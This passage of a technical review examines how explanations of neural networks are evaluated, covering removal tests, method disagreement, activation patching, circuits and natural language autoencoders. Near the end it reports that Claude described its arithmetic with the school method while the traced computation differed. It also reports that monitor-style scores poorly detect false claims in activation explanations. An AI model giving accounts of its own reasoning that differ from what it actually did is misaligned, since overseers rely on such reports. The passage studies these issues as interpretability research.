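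Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, researchers train one that must use a known feature and check that the planned method finds it. A bank could add an invented field to its old applications, shuffle the outcomes so that only this field predicts them, and train a network of the usual design. If SHAP missed the field, the bank would have learned with little effort that SHAP can miss a feature a network depends on. But shuffling the outcomes also removes the relationships between borrowers' details and outcomes that the real model learned, so the test network has the same architecture as the real model but different weights. If the real model has learned to combine postcode with the time of day an application arrives, the bank would have very little idea whether SHAP would reveal this, even if SHAP found the invented field every time.

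## Scoring explanations when the right answer is unknown

A bank's real credit model has no planted feature, so the bank has no known right answer to compare an explanation with. The usual substitute is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. This test needs only the model and some inputs, and an analyst can run it on thousands of cases. But different ways of removing a feature can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

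### Removing the top-ranked features

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion curves for images in 2018. To draw a deletion curve, the analyst removes pixels in order of rank, most important first, and records the model's output $p$ for the class it originally predicted. For insertion, the analyst starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve:

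$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p(x_{-f})\,df,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 p(x_{+f})\,df,$$

where $x_{-f}$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $f$ of its pixels, and $x_{+f}$ contains only that fraction. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.1 otherwise. The review is "superb and moving film". If the analyst deletes "superb", "moving", "film" and "and" in that order, the outputs, starting with the full review, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of $0.25\times(0.9+0.5+0.1+0.1)=0.40$.

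| Ranking of the words | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, film, and | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| superb, film, and, moving | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| film, and, superb, moving | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The second ranking has the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. Adding "superb" first is enough to produce the prediction, but deleting it first doesn't change the prediction because "moving" is still there. Both scores are correct, but insertion measures whether the top-ranked words are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion measures whether they are necessary.

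ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, gives the two properties separate names. For an explanation that selects a set of words $r$ from a text $x$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means that the model needed the selected words, and low sufficiency, which means that those words alone nearly reproduce the output. An explanation that selects only "superb", which the classifier uses, scores 0 on both. One that selects only "film", which the classifier ignores, also scores 0 on comprehensiveness but 0.8 on sufficiency, so only sufficiency distinguishes the two. Selecting both "superb" and "moving" gives the best result on each measure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0. When a method gives every word a number,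 ERASER averages the scores over several cut-offs, such as the top 5 or 20 per cent of words.

Similarly, a bank might refuse a loan for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. A letter that names only one of them states a sufficient reason, but the applicant could fix that problem and be refused again.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The review classifier follows a rule that covers any set of words, but a trained network's output for "and film" may reflect how strange the input is. This is the main objection to removal tests. It also applies to loan forms, because a bank that deletes an applicant's income has to replace it with some number. If she earns £30,000, zero makes her look much poorer and the average may make her look richer, so the two replacements could move the output in opposite directions.

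Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. The retraining makes black or grey patches familiar to the network. A network retrained on ImageNet photographs with 90 per cent of their pixels removed at random still reached an accuracy of about 63 per cent, so much of the fall in an ordinary deletion test may come from unfamiliar inputs. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

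However, the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a bird classifier relies entirely on a watermark, and an explanation correctly attributes its predictions to the watermark alone. ROAR removes the watermark from every picture, and the new network learns to recognise the birds instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much the removed pixels add to what a network could learn from the rest of the image, which can differ from how much the original network relied on those pixels. Outside analysts who cannot retrain the model also cannot use ROAR, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

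Rong and colleagues found another fault in 2022. If an explanation picks out the bird and the analyst blanks those pixels, this leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to classify images by the shapes of their holes. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it takes far less computation and tests the original model. But the neighbours may contain some of the evidence the analyst meant to remove.

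F-Fidelity, a later method from Zheng and colleagues, returns to additional training, but the training doesn't depend on the explanation. The analyst fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts hidden, so the copy gets used to gaps whose shape carries no information about the label. In the test, the analyst hides a random selection of the top-ranked features and never hides more of the input than was hidden in training. Zheng and colleagues checked the score by damaging explanations in controlled steps and testing whether it ranked them by the amount of damage, a useful check that many metrics lack. The fine-tuned copy should be closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it may still behave differently. If the original relied on one small patch, training with random gaps would encourage the copy to find other evidence.

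Each correction has a drawback. Filling a gap crudely produces strange inputs, filling it smoothly can restore the evidence that was removed, and further training changes the model being tested.

### A ranking that depends on the filling

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) measured how much the filling matters. They trained four networks to recognise patterns of failed chips, such as a ring or a scratch, in wafer maps, which are small images marking which chips on a silicon wafer passed or failed. They hypothesised that a heatmap is more faithful when it is computed from the quantities the network itself uses to reach its decision. One network, ViT-Tiny, is a transformer, which passes information between patches of an image using attention weights. For it they used attention rollout, which multiplies those weights through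 the layers. For the other three they used GradCAM, which estimates importance from gradients.

With pixels deleted by setting them to zero, attention rollout scored 0.211 and GradCAM between 0.432 and 0.525. On the two convolutional networks, GradCAM scored 0.486 and 0.544, while deleting pixels in random order scored 0.498 and 0.508, so the heatmaps did not help find the pixels that mattered. GradCAM had passed the weight-randomisation test in 2018. On one of these networks, the heatmap had almost the same blob in the upper-left corner for every wafer, though this was hard to see once the map was laid over the image.

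Jia and colleagues also applied GradCAM to ViT-Tiny, where it scored 0.492. Since both methods were then explaining the same network, this is good evidence that attention rollout's advantage came from the method. The advantage also held on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so it was not a side effect of ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy.

They then repeated the test with blurring instead of zeros, and ran a smaller version of the study on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects.

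| Network and method | Wafers, zeros | Wafers, blurring | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Swin-Tiny, GradCAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, GradCAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet121, GradCAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

These are deletion scores, so lower is better. With blurring, attention rollout drops from first place to third, although the networks and heatmaps are the same. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a heatmap that located the cluster precisely. They prefer zeros for wafers because zero is the background value, but they accept that a wafer with zeros in its interior may not resemble anything in the training data.

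Both points are reasonable, and the scores cannot show which filling is right. On MVTec AD, attention rollout came last, but that comparison used pretrained networks, a different task and a single training run, so the ranking has several possible explanations. The hypothesis about matching the method to the network therefore has good support for wafer maps with zero filling, but rather little beyond that.

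The study included a third method, RISE, which treats the network as a black box. It makes 4,000 copies of the image, hides random parts of each, and gives credit to the parts that were visible when the network's output was high. On the wafers, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks, much better than any other method. Jia and colleagues recommend it as a reference for audits. But RISE finds important pixels by setting others to zero, and the deletion test does almost the same thing, so some of the agreement between the heatmap and the test is built in. If zeros produced misleading outputs, they could distort both the heatmap and its score in the same way. The shared operation doesn't guarantee a good score, since on MVTec AD RISE did worse than GradCAM on all three networks that used it.

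### When methods disagree

An analyst who cannot tell which method is right might run several and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

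The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Almost all of them thought that the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of features that two top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k},$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of $k$ features that two explanations rank highest. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same position, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, by rank correlation or by counting the pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

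They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, has only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but even two random lists of five of the seven features share 71 per cent of their entries on average, and at least 60 per cent. Disagreement was greater on German credit data, which has 20 features, and greater still on news articles, where in most comparisons fewer than a tenth of the top words had the same position in both lists.

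For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches of a photograph. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

These figures don't show how often an explanation is wrong. Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. If a model outputs $3a+b$ and an applicant has $a=1$ and $b=5$, the gradient ranks $a$ first because its weight is 3 and $b$'s is 1, while gradient times input ranks $b$ first because it contributes 5 to the output and $a$ contributes 3. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs for partly hidden inputs,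 so we would expect some agreement between them.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. In 68 per cent of answers, participants judged that the pair mostly or completely disagreed. This doesn't estimate how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a range of agreement. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time. Asked how they settle disagreements, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had none in 86 per cent of responses. This fits the later practitioner survey, in which many respondents did not know how to check an explanation.

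*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about its predictions. This might make the model easier to explain, but once the developer has trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Similar predictions, different heatmaps

The same method can also give different answers for models that perform similarly. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied networks that predict how real an AI-generated image looks to people. Using 1,367 images rated by 25 people, they trained a small readout ten times on top of each of six pretrained networks. The best networks' predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the average ratings. Noise in the ratings limits any model to about 0.82.

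GradCAM maps from the ten versions of each network were similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Agreement between networks was generally weak. For a method that masks squares of several sizes and records the change in output, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, where it was 0.35.

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because all ten versions of a network shared the same pretrained layers and so their maps had much in common before any further training. The maps from each of the two VGG networks had correlations of 0.99 across versions. But once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for image quality, the networks' predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of how real the images looked. Those maps, though very consistent, would therefore be a poor guide to what makes an image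 look real.

The low figures are not evidence that the maps are unfaithful either, because each map may be right about its own network, as with the networks trained on electrocardiograms. But Re Depaolini and Hasson were asking what people rely on when they judge an image. The disagreement is a serious problem for that, because the ratings give no reason to prefer one good network's map to another's. A bank has an easier task in this respect, since it only has to explain the model it used.

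Even then, two methods may differ. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 models, the combined predictor did better than any single model, with a correlation of 0.73. They explained its predictions with both direct masking and LIME, and the two sets of maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Direct masking took several hours for each image, so researchers would be strongly tempted to use only LIME, and they would not discover the disagreement.

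### Scores compared with an engineer's judgement

In *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, Samsami and Nassar (2026) measured faithfulness and plausibility on the same task, detecting cracks in photographs of bridge decks. They applied up to four explanation methods to three networks, calculated deletion and insertion scores using a blurred image to fill in missing pixels, and called the difference between the two scores the faithfulness gap. A civil engineer then rated 71 heatmaps from 1 to 3 for how well they captured the crack, without knowing which method or network had produced them.

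Their main finding is that SHAP was among the most faithful methods on the convolutional networks but gave the least plausible explanations. The engineer rated its scattered pixels 1.13 on average, while the other methods averaged between 2.12 and 2.32.

The low ratings are clear, but the claim about faithfulness depends on which score is used. SHAP had the best gap on MobileNetV3. On ResNet-18, it had the best insertion score of the four methods (0.918) but the worst deletion score (0.428), like the second ranking of the film review, and its gap ranked third. This might be because the evidence along the crack is redundant, or because blurring scattered single pixels removes very little. The published scores are not enough to tell which. Samsami and Nassar mention that deletion and insertion are known to favour certain kinds of heatmap.

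On the transformer, all three methods tested had negative gaps. Score-CAM's gap was −0.101, slightly worse than Grad-CAM++'s −0.040, although the paper describes Score-CAM as the only method to remain informative there. The engineer did rate Score-CAM a little higher, at 1.40 based on five heatmaps, against 1.17 based on six for Grad-CAM++.

Samsami and Nassar report that faithfulness and plausibility were moderately correlated overall, but they don't give a figure. Across the 11 combinations of network and method in their tables, the correlation is about 0.57. Without the transformer, where both kinds of score were poor, it is about −0.13. With only eight points left and one engineer, we read this as no visible relationship. On the two networks where an agency might want to use a heatmap, the engineer's approval did not indicate which heatmap had the better faithfulness score.

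They conclude that agencies should have experts rate explanations before choosing a method. These ratings would help agencies avoid heatmaps that inspectors cannot use, but they would not expose a shortcut, because the engineer would give a low rating to a heatmap that correctly highlighted the shortcut.

### What a good score supports

Removal tests are only one of many ways to evaluate explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. It excludes experiments with people, so all the metrics can be computed automatically. It lists seven qualities they are meant to capture: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity is the closest to faithfulness. An explanation can be short, quick to compute and stable under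 small changes to the input but still be wrong about the model.

In the wafer study, GradCAM on DenseNet121 had an average stability of 0.891 out of 1, higher than attention rollout's 0.845, though its deletion score was no better than random. A heatmap that was the same for every input would have perfect stability. A claim of "strong evaluation results" therefore conveys very little unless the paper names the metric.

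A good deletion score on the wafers supports only the claim that, on these images, setting the top-ranked pixels to zero lowered this network's output faster than setting random pixels to zero. The claim needs to specify the network, the fill value and the random comparison. Without that comparison, a deletion score of 0.49 might look respectable, but a random ranking turned out to achieve the same score. Because the score is an average over many images, it is weak evidence about any one of them. It also doesn't show how the network combines the pixels that matter.

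Reporting more metrics adds little evidence when they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a false explanation has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of four tests. If the tests' errors are independent, its chance of passing all four is $0.2^4$, or 0.16 per cent. But deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can all fill in missing inputs the same way. If the false explanation passes one test because that filling produces misleading outputs, it may pass the other three as well. Its chance of passing all four could then be close to 20 per cent, and the three extra scores would add almost nothing.

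Testing an explanation with a second set of replacement values is more informative than computing a second score with the same values. For a loan decision, the bank could replace the applicant's income with the average, then with incomes from similar applicants, and check whether the explanation holds up both times. It could also look for pairs of real applications that differ mainly in the feature cited in the explanation. Such pairs are scarce and usually differ in other ways too, but they let the bank run the test without inventing an applicant.

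## Interventions inside the network

Deletion tests and other changes to the input cannot distinguish two programs that reach the same answers by different steps. To check a claim about the steps, researchers change a number inside the network while it runs.

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary units called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. At the end, the models give every possible next token a score called a logit.

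### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks the method down into three runs. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In the clean run, the researcher saves the model's activations for this sentence. In the corrupted run, the second "John" is changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved value from the clean run. If the model's output moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information that affects the choice.

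Let $L$ be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 12 in the clean run, 12 and 15 in the corrupted run, and 13.2 and 14.7 in the patched run. Then $L$ is 3, −3 and −1.5, and the share is $(-1.5+3)/(3+3)=0.25$. "John" still has the higher logit in the patched run, so a researcher who looked only at the model's answer would miss the effect.

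Probabilities can mislead too. If only the two names are possible, raising $L$ from −3 to −1.5 adds 0.135 to the probability of "Mary", and raising it by another 1.5, to 0, adds 0.318. Two heads with equal effects on $L$ would therefore look unequal if the researcher patched one after the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probabilities can also hide heads that push towards the wrong answer.

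The direction of the patch also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads both carry the name and either is enough, like "superb" and "moving" in the film review. Restoring one head brings back the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one makes the model lose the answer.

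Researchers also have to decide how to corrupt the sentence. Some add random noise to the key words, and others swap in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". An earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the measured effect peaked clearly in those layers, around layer 16, when they used noise, but the peak was only a fifth to a half as high when they swapped words. In another task, noise made one head appear to harm performance, although other evidence indicated that it helped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never reaches on real text, much as grey patches can in an image test, and they recommend swapping words.

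### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a refined form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases.

Their explanation is a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They attribute these steps to groups of heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups, including some that lower the correct name's score.

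Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they kept the circuit's heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The average $L$ fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. This figure applies only to the attention heads, because they left every MLP in place. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

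A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. If a model computes the answer twice, in separate places, either place alone will reproduce it. To be complete, a circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the full model. Writing $F$ for the average of $L$, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads that the researchers remove from both. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the score reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

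Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some other heads are removed. Each head passed, but some changed $L$ by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, which left out several heads, including those that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's $L$, closer than the 26-head circuit's 0.46. Yet removing random heads or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. When the most damaging sets of heads were removed, the two circuits did about equally badly.

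Some of the missing mechanism becomes active only when other components are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, $L$ fell by just 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. A component can therefore be important even if removing it has almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model rated "John" the more likely answer in 23.4 per cent of such cases, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model detects repetition. They concede that someone could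 have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do in them.

### A score that depends on how heads are removed

The 87 per cent also depends on choices about how the test is run that have little to do with the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with different ways of removing the heads outside the circuit. When they cut the connections between components instead of replacing whole outputs, the score rose, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 per cent. When they took the replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average, the score was generally lower.

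A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But the percentages for the separate sentences are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Their circuit matches the model on average, but Miller and colleagues found that it doesn't on many individual sentences, which matters for local explanations because they concern individual predictions.

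The wafer study had a similar problem choosing between zeros and blurring, but with circuits, Miller and colleagues showed why the choice matters. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings were known. One connection in it carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information and breaks the program, while replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit therefore depends on whether finding the positions is part of the task. When the researchers used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automated search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

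This makes the conflicting scores less alarming, since some of them measure different things. A statement such as "these heads perform the task" is also incomplete until the researcher says what the rest of the network is allowed to contribute.

The size of a circuit depends on how faithful the researcher requires it to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit for the same naming task needed 512 connections to reach 70 per cent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. A second model, trained to resist adversarial inputs, needed more connections than the ordinary model at 70 per cent but only 2,000 at 95 per cent, so which model has the smaller circuit depends on the threshold.

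A circuit may also depend on the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically found circuits containing 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of only 0.07 on those sentences, while a circuit found on a variant of the task labelled "letter" scored 0.42 on them. These circuits are much weaker than the hand-built one, so the results are better evidence about automatic discovery at this size than about the 26 heads.

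### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Heads and single units are convenient parts to study because the architecture defines them, but a network may represent more features than it has units, so that the features overlap. To separate them, a sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

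$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

This objective does not reward features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers name the features afterwards, and usually score a name by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. A name for something that merely occurs alongside the real feature can score just as well as the correct name.

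In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used similar features to trace how a model produced individual answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs through sparse features, then substituted it for the MLPs to form a replacement model. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

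Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, which suggested that the model had first identified the state. When they suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They ran this test on the original model rather than the replacement model, so a graph that misdescribed the original could have failed it. Šekrst and Geld, who severely criticise other methods, regard this kind of test as the best available standard.

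The same team found that the model planned rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the next line began, and suppressing them made the model end that line differently.

In one arithmetic example, the model's explanation of its calculation differed from the traced account. To add 36 and 59, the model appeared to use one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the calculation, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it didn't match the graph. The conclusion that the model misdescribed its calculation is therefore only as reliable as the graph.

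The graphs leave a good deal out. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on a smaller research model and reported that their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the missing activity back as error terms, which make the outputs match but have no interpretation. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas intervention is strong evidence about one intermediate step on one prompt, but much weaker evidence that an untested graph of another answer would be right.

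### When an intervention supports the wrong explanation

An intervention may change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda (ICLR 2024) demonstrated this problem for patches that replace only part of an activation.

Patching one direction of an activation can change the output even when that activation never affects the choice of name on ordinary sentences. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when John is the repeated name and −1 when Mary is, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary sentences. The clean activation is then $(1,0)$ and the corrupted one is $(-1,0)$. A researcher who thinks the model stores the name along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ patches only that direction. The difference between the activations is $(2,0)$ and its diagonal part is $(1,1)$,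 so the patched activation is $(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$. The second number is now 1, so the output changes and the researcher's mistaken theory appears to be right. Copying the entire clean activation would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged, which is one way to discover the mistake.

A feature that people can read may reflect the input more than anything the network learned, as with the saliency maps that changed little when the weights were randomised. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights produced features whose names scored about as well as those for a trained transformer's features. Text already has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it. Swapping Texas for California is stronger evidence of what the network learned, because a random network would have no correct answer to change.

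Several explanations can also pass the same tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic problems and searched exhaustively for explanations of how they worked. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms that matched the same network's internal values. For example, a network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on might check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Larger models have to use their components for many tasks, which could rule out some of these alternatives, but more than one may remain.

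The usual formal standard for matching an algorithm to a network is causal abstraction. The researcher chooses a map that links the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. They then take the value of one variable from a second input, put it into the network's run on the first input, and check that the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The score is the proportion of swaps that give matching outputs. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score on the indirect-object task using language models with random weights.

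The two loan programs show how this can happen. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the program that multiplies $a$ and $b$ instead adds them and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. They could define the "total" as $a+b$ and set it to 2 by making both values 1, to 1 by making just one of them 1, and to 0 by making both 0. Every swap would give the predicted output, so the false claim would pass the test.

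Allowing only simple linear changes reveals the error. Raising the total from 1 to 2 along the direction $(1,1)$ changes $(1,0)$ to $(1.5,0.5)$, which gives a product of 0.75 instead of the predicted 1. But a real network might store a variable in a complicated way, and the same restriction could then lead researchers to reject a true claim. Researchers need an independent reason to think that the network stores information in the simple form they assume in the test.

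Researchers can calibrate these methods on networks whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, and InterpBench, from 2024, provides more realistic transformers with known circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that these datasets test whether a method can locate the right components, but not whether it can explain what they do. It builds on InterpBench to create a benchmark for explanations. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still finds no widely accepted standards for evaluating mechanistic methods. It also leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective right answer. Explanations of networks compiled from a program do have one, apart from choices such as how to treat positions, but explanations of trained networks may not.

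### Turning activations into text

Attribution graphs take a great deal of work for each prompt. In May 2026, Anthropic released a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered activation $\hat h$ is close to the original $h$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

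$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. It does not mean that 70 per cent of the text is true.

The objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To make it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that precedes each activation, and then penalise the verbaliser for departing far from the style of those summaries.

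Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Their example is an explanation that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the reconstruction, and the system could replace it with a false claim without losing much of its score. A false claim scores worse only if its wording moves the reconstruction further from the original activation.

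*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a similar prediction on 40 conversations. The scoring method ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true account higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The text identified the activation very reliably, but the score was a poor guide to whether each claim was true.

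The developers' own results support this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. On average, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking a single claim. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These results don't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which readers can't check against the input.

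The developers tested the explanations by intervention as well as by reconstruction. In one test, they took the explanation produced just after "grab it", changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted the related words to match, and ran both the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting activations to Opus 4.6's own activation at that point. The model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright, which is closer to ordinary patching, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the rhyme plan.

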